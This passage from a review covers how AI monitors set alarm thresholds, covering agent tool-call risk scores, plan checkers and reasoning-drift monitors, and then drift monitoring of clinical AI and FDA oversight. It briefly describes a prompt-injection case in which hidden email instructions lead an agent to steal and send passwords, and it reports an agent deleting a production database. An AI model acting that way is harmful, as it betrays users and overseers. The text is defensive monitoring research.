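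The monitors in this test assigned each moment of a task one of a few risk levels. Suppose 30 of 199 successful tasks reach the highest level at some point. An alarm at that level would have a corrected false alarm rate of 31/200, or 15.5%, which is over the budget. There is no higher level, so the only threshold within the budget is one that flags nothing. A finer scale might separate some of those 30 tasks from the failures, but only if the signal differs between them.

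The best result was on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, where one setting detected 84% of failures with a 9% false alarm rate. On two other benchmarks, no setting detected more than about a third of failures. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors that read a model's internal activity, credits *PrefixGuard* with showing that a monitor can rank cases well and still give no usable alarms at low false alarm rates.

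### The risk of a tool and the risk of a call

Agents raise a further problem, because the same tool can be harmless in one call and dangerous in the next. An agent may use a program that runs commands on a computer to list the files in a folder, then read an email with hidden instructions and use the same program to collect passwords and send them to a stranger. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates capability risk, which depends on what a tool can do in general, from activation risk, which depends on what a particular call would do.

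STARS calculates a score for each. The capability score uses the tool's permissions, the wording of its description and the trustworthiness of its publisher. The activation score combines five signals: the intent of the user's request, the sensitivity of the details passed to the tool, the reliability of earlier tool outputs, the course of the task so far, and whether untrusted material is flowing into a risky action. STARS rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

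R = w₁ × capability + w₂ × activation, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

One setting in the paper weights the capability score by 0.55 and the activation score by 0.45, pauses a call for review at a total of 0.60 and blocks it at 0.75. Suppose the command program has a capability score of 0.5. If the activation score for listing files is 0.05, the total is 0.275 + 0.0225, or about 0.30, and the call goes ahead. If the activation score after the suspicious email is 0.75, the total is about 0.61, and the call waits for review. A score based on the tool alone would be the same for both calls.

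To test a risk score, Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 proposed calls by expanding a pool of example cases with templates and rewrites by a language model. Each record is labelled allow, escalate or block. To test the score on an unfamiliar threat, they excluded 450 records of one attack type from the training and validation data. In this type of attack, instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads.

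The benchmark gives each record a target score, which the risk score should match:

target = 0.65 × label + 0.35 × heuristic

The label counts as 0 for allow, 0.5 for escalate and 1 for block. The heuristic is a formula based on the type of attack, the context, the tool's permissions and the quality of the evidence. No part of the target comes from observed harm. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that they had no independent human ratings on a continuous scale, and that the target is not the probability that an attack succeeds.

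A record counts as high-risk if its target is at least 0.7. The target of a record labelled "escalate" can be at most 0.675, so only records labelled "block" can qualify. For the unfamiliar attack, 164 of the 450 records have that label. The test therefore measures how well a score identifies the calls that the benchmark's makers would have blocked.

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Researchers draw the curve by ranking all calls by score and moving down the list. At each point they record the share of calls so far that are high-risk (precision) and the share of all high-risk calls found so far (recall). A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while a random one has an area close to the share of high-risk calls, here 0.364. The combined score reached 0.439, the activation scorer alone 0.405, and the best method based only on the tool 0.380. The combined score therefore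 improved on chance for an unfamiliar attack, but only by about 12% of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one.

If reviewers have time for a tenth of the 450 calls and check the 45 with the highest combined scores, they will see 25 high-risk calls, and the other 139 will go ahead without review. Among 45 calls, a random selection would include about 16 high-risk ones, the activation scorer finds 24, and a perfect ranking would find 45. On 450 records of familiar attack types, also with 45 reviews, the combined score did no better than the simple capability score, and each found about nine of the 76 high-risk calls.

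The calibration error on the unfamiliar attack was 0.289 for the activation scorer and 0.298 for the combined score. To compute this error, researchers group calls with similar scores and measure how far each group's average score lies from its average target. A typical gap of 0.29 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. In other results from the same paper, apparently from a different configuration, the combined score has the lower error on the same attack, at 0.098 compared with 0.331 for the activation scorer. It is therefore unclear from the benchmark which of the two is better calibrated. Even a perfect result would show only that the scores agree with the target, not that one in ten calls scored 0.1 leads to harm.

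The choice of thresholds had a much larger effect than these differences between scores. With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, the system caught 16% of malicious calls in the unfamiliar attack, blocked no harmless calls and let 89% of legitimate tasks finish. A second policy, with lower thresholds and more weight on activation, ranked the calls as well as the first. It caught 52% of malicious calls but blocked 34% of harmless ones, and only 51% of legitimate tasks finished.

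### Where the weights come from

Every score of this kind depends on the weight given to each warning sign. STARS sets the weights for combining its two scores by a search using 500 validation records, so any errors in the labels carry over into the weights. The other systems in this section set their weights differently.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. Nine fixed rules look for problems such as missing permissions or irreversible actions, and a separate check looks for passwords and sensitive files in the details of each step. A logistic regression trained on examples then turns nine features of the plan, including its length, its cost and whether it deletes anything, into a score between 0 and 1.

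The raw scores were overconfident, so Hossain and colleagues passed them through a fitted curve, a method called Platt scaling:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × raw score + b)))

The values of a and b were chosen to match the labels of 60 calibration cases. On 128 test cases, the calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.013. This is a good result, but the test is narrow because all the cases come from a synthetic set of 428 plans that a program generated from nine templates. It is also unclear how the cases were divided. The 300 training cases and 128 test cases already add up to 428, but the paper describes another 63 for choosing thresholds, so some cases may have been used for two purposes.

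Adding the learned score to NEXUS's rules did not improve detection. The rules alone and the full system each caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and flagged one of 25 safe ones. The learned score alone, with an alarm threshold of 0.70, caught 39. A retrained version of the same model caught 97 by itself, so the high threshold probably explains much of the shortfall. The score mainly helps NEXUS choose a response when a plan breaks exactly one critical rule. NEXUS blocks the plan if the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. This moved 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", all of them labelled "block", and raised the share of plans that received the correct response from 37% to 64%.

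NEXUS did less well outside its own templates. Hossain and colleagues wrote 200 further cases without using the rules' vocabulary, and NEXUS stopped or questioned 16 of the 35 plans among them that it should have allowed. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark by other researchers, it flagged about 70% of the harmful cases and 68% of the harmless ones, hardly better than guessing. Harmful and harmless cases in AgentHarm often use the same tools and differ in the user's purpose, but Hossain and colleagues had left the user's request out of the plan. They present this as a limit of any monitor that checks only plans. It is also a problem of construct validity, because the score measures how dangerous a plan's structure looks, not what the user intends.

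Danger can also build up over several steps. In one test session, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and sends the contents to an outside address. When NEXUS judged each turn separately, it missed the critical turn in all 95 unsafe sessions. After Hossain and colleagues gave it a memory of exposed files, permissions, costs and earlier unsafe attempts, it caught all 95 and raised no alarm in 25 harmless sessions. Because they wrote both the sessions and the memory rules, the result shows that the mechanism works, but not how often such sequences would go undetected in practice.

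The risk scores in *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) rely on judgement. KYA, short for "Know Your Agents", is open-source software that adds up points for an agent's properties. Every agent starts with 5 points. A tool that can change data adds 4, and running without human oversight adds 30. Certain combinations multiply the total, which is capped at 100. In one example, an agent that runs code and accepts input from users has 63 points. KYA multiplies this by 1.5 to get 94, which moves the agent from "high" to "critical", where it needs explicit approval. A multiplier of 1.3 would give 82 and keep the agent in the "high" group.

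A second part of KYA responds to behaviour. It counts events such as attempts to use a forbidden tool and adds up to 50 points:

added points = min(50, sum of wₛ × log₂(1 + cₛ))

where c is the number of events of type s in the past day and w is the weight of that type. The logarithm keeps one repeated event from dominating. Quadri writes that one forbidden tool attempt and one data leak should look more suspicious than ten forbidden attempts. With equal weights, however, the formula gives 2 for the first agent and about 3.5 for the second. The claim holds only if a leak weighs at least about two and a half times as much as a forbidden attempt.

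Quadri states that the weights come from published guidance, internal attack tests and expert judgement, and that nobody has calibrated them against incident records. He calls this calibration the most consequential future work. The closest he comes to checking the weights is a reconstruction of a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. KYA gives the reconstructed agent a "critical" score of 91 points, but the outcome was already known, and Quadri treats the case as a single data point. In a separate test, KYA blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 attacks, including some that it only logged. The test contained only attacks, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate.

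Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give agents in banks a score from a short formula:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score up to 20. The maximum risk score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier and face the strictest tests, while those below 15.2 are in the bottom tier. An agent that executes trades, with full autonomy, an impact of 10 and a tool score of 13, gets 35.2. A document indexer with 60 read-only tools gets only 9.2, because the formula caps the tool score to keep a long list of harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous.

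All of these numbers are design choices, and some agents score close to a tier boundary. One agent that prepares capital reports has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 12.5, for a total score of 29.0. The head of the business line assigns the impact score, and the chief risk officer countersigns it. If they chose 9 instead of 10, the total would fall to 26.6 and the agent would move down to the middle tier.

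The tiers do not change with behaviour, so Narayanan and Nagaraj add a monitor for the agent's written reasoning. It converts the reasoning into vectors, averages recent ones and measures how far this average has moved from an approved baseline. The alarm threshold depends on how much two such averages differ by chance. The monitor compares 500 baseline samples with only 100 recent ones, and the small recent group increases the chance variation, which is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut estimates the variation by comparing two halves of the baseline, which gives only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In the simulation, this mistake produced false alarms about 90% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%.

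With the corrected threshold, the monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning had changed and none of the ten others. However, the agents were simulated, the vectors were random numbers, and the change was large. Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

Nobody has compared any of these four scores with later harm in real use, so their predictive validity has not been shown. An operator could still use them to decide which calls or agents to examine first, but there is no evidence yet that a score of 80 means twice the risk of a score of 40.

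### False alarms when harm is rare

Benchmarks contain many more unsafe cases than most real systems produce. In NEXUS's test set, 80% of plans were unsafe. In the STARS test on the unfamiliar attack, 36% of cases were high-risk, and Mistral got 74% of its mathematics problems wrong. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct on these benchmarks than in use, although the high share of unsafe cases does not bias the detection rate or the false alarm rate.

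The share of alarms that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of harmful cases, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. A monitor with d = 90% and f = 30% would be right in about 90% of its alarms on Mistral's solutions. If it had the same two rates on the solutions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which got only 10% wrong, it would be right in 25%.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about one in 100, are correct.

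The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be correct. The conformal rule needs about 10,000 labelled safe cases to set a threshold that strict, more than three times the size of the whole STARS benchmark. NEXUS raised one false alarm among 25 safe plans, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

The rarity of unsafe plans also undermines calibration. NEXUS's score is accurate on a benchmark where 80% of plans are unsafe. If only one plan in 10,000 were unsafe, and safe and unsafe plans otherwise looked as they do in the benchmark, a plan with a score of 0.75 would be unsafe about seven times in 100,000, which is below the average of ten for all plans. An operator can correct the score with Bayes' theorem, but needs to know roughly how common unsafe plans are in operation.

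It also matters whether false alarms are counted per action or per task, because they build up over an agent's actions as they do over a hospital's weekly tests. Calibrating on complete tasks, as Schirmer and colleagues do with complete texts, prevents this buildup.

One way to address the problem is triage, matching the response to the strength of the evidence. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies conformal calibration to agents that search documents and use tools. After an alarm, its agent can decline to answer, search again, switch to a safer tool or hand the case to a person. The method first finds the thresholds that meet the risk limit, then accounts for how often each would trigger an intervention. Ten thousand unnecessary searches in a million actions may do little harm, but interrupting a person 10,000 times would be a heavy burden. *ConfGuard* cites nuisance alarms as the reason people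 switch off monitoring on industrial machines.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use two alarm levels. If an agent's reasoning drifts past the threshold by up to 50%, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working. Beyond that, the system takes the agent offline, along with every agent that depends on it. A mild alarm also becomes severe if nobody resolves it within 2 to 14 days, depending on the tier, so a review team that falls behind could cause shutdowns.

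A second check can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose a slower monitor examines the 10,098 flagged actions, detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would pass on about 89 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half would be correct, but it would miss about ten harmful actions that the first monitor caught. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. If the second monitor tends to repeat the first one's mistakes and confirms half of the false alarms, fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms will be correct.

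The second check can be slow because it runs only on flagged plans. NEXUS takes about 0.2 milliseconds per plan, so it could screen a million plans in under four minutes. GPT-4o, a much older model than those now in use, was more accurate than NEXUS on the 200 additional cases but took about 1.2 seconds for each. At that speed, GPT-4o would take about two weeks to check a million plans one after another, but less than four hours to check the 10,098 flagged ones. Hossain and colleagues suggest such a combination but have not tested it.

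Operators can also decide in advance how much to review and start with the highest scores. If a team has time for 500 of the 10,098 alarms and picks them at random, it will find about five of the 100 harmful actions. It would find more by using a score that ranks the alarms well, which is why STARS measures results at a fixed review budget. The team would also need to check some unflagged actions at random, because reviewing only alarms doesn't show what the monitor missed.

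*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses a budget to limit an agent's losses. It gives the agent a reserve of capital and charges a price for each risky action, based on how much worse the action could turn out than a fixed safe alternative. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft that a person must approve. When the price exceeds what is left in the reserve, the system uses the alternative or passes the decision to a person. In a test on a working database, three language models caused no losses under a small budget, but small budgets also led the system to refuse much of what the agents proposed. Across four settings, the capital needed to permit half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a budget that suits one setting may be far too small for another. The operator must also decide in advance which refunds count as large, and Chen has not yet tested how much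 the results depend on that choice.

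## Monitoring records from hospitals

Hospital records let researchers compare a model's predictions with what later happened to patients. But the outcomes arrive late, and doctors often change them by acting on the prediction. The studies also differ in what they can show. In some, a monitor ran while staff were using the model. In others, researchers ran old records through a monitor, or only measured afterwards how much performance had changed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, warns that authors often cite these different kinds of study as if they supported the same claims. A study without an alarm rule can show that a model got worse, but not whether a monitor would have detected the decline in time.

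### A control chart for X-ray findings

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine starts turning out faulty parts. A common type is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small pieces of evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a risk-adjusted CUSUM to follow how often two commercial AI products reported each finding on chest X-rays. For every scan, a simple model predicts the chance of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. The chart then adds

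W = ln [P(output if the odds have doubled) / P(output if nothing has changed)]

and never lets the total drop below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Suppose the tool normally reports an enlarged heart in 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If the odds doubled, these shares would rise to about 18% and 46%. A positive output in a younger patient therefore adds ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.60, while one in an older patient adds only 0.43 because it is less surprising. Six scans might go like this:

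| Scan | Patient | Enlarged heart reported? | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older | No | −0.26 | 0 |
| 2 | Younger | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Younger | No | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Older | Yes | +0.43 | 0.93 |
| 5 | Younger | Yes | +0.60 | 1.53 |
| 6 | Older | No | −0.26 | 1.27 |

With a limit of 3, the chart would need roughly 100 scans of younger patients to detect a doubling of the odds. A total of 3 means that the evidence since the last reset favours a doubling by a factor of e³, or about 20, the same factor that the gambler needed in the betting test. But the chart resets her money to one dollar whenever it falls below that, so it has the same trade-off between speed and false alarms as restarting the betting test. Luis and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 stable runs for each finding and set the limit so that about 5% of them would cross it during the study. They used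 a second chart for each finding to detect a halving of the odds.

The team ran the charts on 898 past X-rays from one British hospital trust and got four alarms. One product seemed to report hazy upper lungs too often and two signs of an ageing aorta too rarely, and the other seemed to report masses in the middle of the chest too often. Nobody compared these alarms with diagnoses, so the number of false ones is unknown. All four could be false, because with a 5% chance of a false alarm per chart, 80 charts would give four on average even if nothing had changed, and the team didn't correct for the number of charts. Neither company updated its product during the study, so any real change must have come from the patients or the images.

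A separate check for unusual images flagged 78 of the 898. Most had a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient. However, the threshold was close to the 90th percentile of the scores, so the method would flag nearly a tenth of the images in any collection, whatever their quality. At the second trust, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them, so neither analysis was possible. The research team included staff of Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

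### Calibration over time

A system's predictions can become wrong while its outputs stay stable, so detecting the errors requires data on outcomes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) measured the performance of four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation used for 18 to 24 months. The systems predicted deterioration on the wards (System A), sepsis (System B), a diagnosis in outpatient clinics (System C), and bad outcomes after a CT or MR scan (System D). Together they made about 1.8 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

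Kopanitsa tracked two properties. One was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other was calibration, which analysts can summarise by fitting a line:

log-odds of the actual event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme.

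In the first six months, the AUROC of the ward system barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope b fell from 1.01 to 0.88. After that, the AUROC averaged 0.78 and the slope 0.71, with an intercept a of −0.36. If the slope and intercept describe the same line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. Such a model still ranks patients fairly well, but a rule such as "call the doctor above 50%" no longer corresponds to the same actual risk. The sepsis system followed the same pattern, but the scan system's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while its slope fell only from 1.03 to 0.89. A hospital should therefore chart both the AUROC and the slope.

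Kopanitsa also recorded how many inputs were missing or late. These counts can be measured without outcomes, and they changed before calibration did or at the same time. In the ward system, the association with calibration was about eight times as strong for missing inputs as for changes in patient demographics. But missing inputs and miscalibration both grew gradually, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The study set no alarm threshold for missing inputs, so it reports no detection delay or false alarm rate.

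Kopanitsa blames part of the problem on late labels. This is plausible for the outpatient system, whose diagnoses took two to eight weeks to arrive. But outcomes arrived within three days for the ward system and within two weeks for the sepsis system, and both systems' calibration slipped over months. Those outcomes arrived early enough for a monthly calibration chart to have shown the decline.

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that kept its performance in live use at an American academic medical centre. The model predicts whether cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days. The team tracked "leading indicators" as well as outcomes, to show the health of the model before the 30 days are over.

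### When the outcome becomes rarer

A model's measured performance can fall even if the model has not deteriorated. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict death or admission to hospital within 90 days. The study covered 7.2 million veterans, with scores from 2016 to 2020 and outcomes up to 2021. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, 18.3% died or entered hospital in the first year and 14.3% in the last. The last year had about 18,000 more false positives than it would have had at the original false positive rate.

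Over the same period, the outcome rate among all veterans fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score always flags the top tenth, so fewer events in the population mean fewer events among those flagged. The share of all events that occurred in flagged veterans hardly changed, going from 48.4% to 48.0%. If it had not changed at all, the proportion of flagged veterans with an event would still have dropped to about 14.4%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the outcome becoming rarer rather than from worse ranking. This may also be why retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

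Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, but about two-thirds of it had already appeared in outcomes measured by March 2020, mostly before the pandemic reached American hospitals. A yearly check would have revealed this drop that spring. The study was retrospective and used no alarms. This version of the score went live only in January 2019, so the researchers calculated scores for earlier dates retroactively.

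### Watching inputs and watching performance

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group. They ran the images through a research model that looks for 14 findings. One monitor tracked the model's AUROC. Another condensed each image into a list of numbers, added the model's outputs, and tested whether recent images differed from earlier ones.

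When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the AUROC stayed flat, but the input monitor raised an alarm after a delay that the paper does not quantify. Part of the delay may come from the design, because each comparison needed 500 images from a 30-day window, and the researchers had to lengthen the window when the pandemic kept other patients away. Radiologists had found the change obvious.

The flat AUROC does not prove that the model was safe, because COVID-19 was not among the model's 14 findings and the score could not reflect a failure to recognise it. The alarm does not prove harm either. Kore and colleagues repeatedly applied a 5% significance test without correction, which makes some false alarms likely, and they did not count how many occurred.

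In further experiments, they changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each group, the monitor detected the change when they replaced 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With 500 images, it never detected the excess of men. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Kore and colleagues also describe a case in which input monitoring keeps performance monitoring accurate. Suppose a hospital checks a model every month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once its mix of patients. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the check shows an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still shows 9.2% until somebody notices the change and draws a new sample.

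Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran a label-free monitor on the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The monitor looked for changes in the outputs of a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, one from 2015 and the other from 2018. With these changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The monitor raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. The study does not report a change in performance for that switch, so the monitor may have missed a harmful change or been right not to raise an alarm.

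The result also depended on the length of the period compared. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with the time before it, but with a moving 14-day window, the monitor raised alarms in April 2020, during the first wave. Again, they did not count false alarms. At the 1% threshold they used to trigger retraining, daily tests over the 18 months they simulated would give about five false alarms on average if nothing had changed.

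Retraining after alarms reportedly raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. This figure is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model without retraining would have had to score 0.56 or less, hardly better than guessing, but it scored around 0.8 for most groups of diseases.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel uses to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. Monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in the results of a blood test called LDH. Clalit then ran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024 with and without a correction. The shift was real but posed little danger. It would have mattered more if the model had relied more heavily on that test.

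In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show the same distinction under controlled conditions. They altered public chest X-rays in 30 ways and fed them to two models. A monitor of the models' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. In six further tests, they changed the internal representations without changing any output. The representation monitor raised an alarm every time, and the output monitor never did. The average change in the predicted probabilities best indicated how much the accuracy of those probabilities worsened, but one of the internal signals best indicated the loss of ranking ability. An input alarm alone is therefore not enough reason to switch a model off.

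### When a prediction prevents its own outcome

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The doctors treat all 100, which prevents 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. The records then show that only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the model looks half as accurate as it was. A control chart set to expect 40 would raise an alarm because the model's flags led to effective treatment.

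The same 20 events could also come from a bad model. If only 20 of the 100 patients would have deteriorated and the treatment did nothing, the records would look identical.

Retraining on these records can harm patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that a new model would learn the risk in a hospital that already acts on predictions, which is 20% in the example. If the hospital treats only patients above 30%, it would stop treating this group, and 40 of them would deteriorate.

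Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the unit offers an artificial lung only to patients with a chance above 10%, so the patient does not get one and dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, and retraining then lowers the estimate for the next similar patient.

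This problem casts some doubt on Kopanitsa's results. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would lower the event rate where predictions are highest, which would reduce the calibration slope. The slope fell most in the two systems that triggered alerts or escalation lists, and less in the two that only displayed a result. The regressions did not adjust for treatment. However, calibration was only weakly associated with how staff responded to the alerts, so the cause remains uncertain.

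An imaging tool can influence the labels used to monitor it. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, suggest using the radiologist's final report as a substitute for the true diagnosis. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may adopt it. At the second hospital trust in the study by Luis and colleagues, the fitted rate at which four junior radiologists accepted the AI's output rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. Without true diagnoses, nobody can tell whether they had learned to trust a good tool or had stopped checking it.

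### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set, and record how many deteriorate. In the example, about 40% of the flagged patients in this group would deteriorate, which is the figure the hospital needs. The hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 92 flagged patients to measure this figure to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Treatment saves 20 in 100, so about 18 of the 92 would deteriorate avoidably, or fewer if doctors recognised some of these patients without the alert.

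This trade-off is hard to escape because the more events the alerts prevent, the more misleading the ordinary records become and the more patients a hold-out set harms. Continuous monitoring also needs new hold-out patients in every period. A hospital could withhold alerts for everyone for a while, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) notes that it would have to furlough or reassign the team that normally responds.

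Chen and colleagues try to get more information out of each randomised trial than the usual method, which evaluates the model only on the control group. Averaging the results from the control and treated groups is biased and can favour the wrong model. A model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most will appear to perform badly in the treated group, because treatment keeps those patients well.

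The method reweights the treated patients instead. It uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk of deteriorating without treatment. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient who would have deteriorated and 0.7 of one who would not. A second version starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and corrects for the estimated effect of treatment, and the final estimate averages the two. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method chose the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. The correction is unbiased only if the estimated risks and treatment effects are unbiased, and estimates of both are poor in small trials.

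Hospitals without a trial can look at flagged patients whom doctors did not treat. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave 20 untreated. If they chose at random, eight of the 20 would deteriorate, and the estimate would be a correct 40%. But doctors usually leave the patients who look healthiest. If only three of the 20 deteriorate, the estimate is 15%, even less accurate than the uncorrected figure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that the same selection makes the model look better than it is among patients with a low predicted risk.

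Causal adjustment is meant to correct for the doctors' choices about whom to treat. Inverse propensity weighting works like the weighted audits of suspicious scans: if one in five patients with the same recorded characteristics goes untreated, each untreated one counts five times. The method fails if the doctors acted on reasons they did not record, such as how a patient looked at the bedside. It also requires some untreated patients of every kind, but many hospitals treat everybody above a fixed score and so have no untreated patients above it to reweight.

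*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) avoids these weights by checking performance among patients with given characteristics instead of on average. How often doctors treat each kind of patient then doesn't matter, provided the records contain enough information about how doctors decide on treatment. Feng and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describe the tradeoffs of stricter checks. A limit on average accuracy is easy to understand but can hide failures in small groups. A rule that no group's predicted risk may be too extreme is more sensitive and can raise an alarm sooner, but the alarm may concern only a tiny group, or a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

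When a hospital uses a fixed threshold to decide whom to treat, reweighting is impossible, but patients just above and below the threshold can be compared. If the threshold is a predicted risk of 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes reveals the effect of the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method, called regression discontinuity, to models and thresholds that change during use. The hospital does not have to withhold any alerts to use this method. But it measures the combined effect of the model and the treatment, and only for patients near the threshold, so it provides little information about the model's accuracy for patients at highest risk.

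All these methods need records of more than whether the model was switched on. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates four steps: use of the model, the clinician's decision, the treatment the patient received, and the outcome. Details such as muted alerts matter because many hospitals let staff silence a sepsis alert for a time, and silencing an early false alarm can suppress a later alert that the patient needs. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* accounted for this in the second version of a widely used model from the software company Epic, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

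### What the FDA asks for

The FDA has so far relied on recommendations and questions. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, it advised that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes in performance.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a new assessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA said the request created no new regulatory expectations. Medical Device Network reported that the FDA asked because companies mostly evaluate their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are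 not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sees a change of emphasis, because most earlier FDA guidance on real-world evidence concerned one-time studies.

Another law firm's review, Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's priorities for 2026, but as work still to come. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has also published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), with separate chapters on monitoring and real-world performance. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* observes that American and European authorities urge monitoring without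 specifying how to detect a decline in performance. A manufacturer could therefore follow the advice by checking only a yearly average, which would miss most of the problems described in this section.

### Gaps in adverse-event reports

Regulators also collect reports of harm and malfunction. In the United States, manufacturers must report these events to a public FDA database called MAUDE, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily.

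*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports on AI devices and found that four important fields varied widely in completeness. The analysis counted blank fields and "No information" as missing but "Not applicable" as complete, so the share of useful entries may be lower than the share of complete ones.

The reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* searched the databases of several regulators and found that their device codes do not identify AI. Researchers had to adapt each search to the local terminology and screen the results by hand, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace them. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* therefore matched reports to devices by product and manufacturer name.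 Such a search can miss reports that misspell a name and pick up faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable on a scanner that uses AI.

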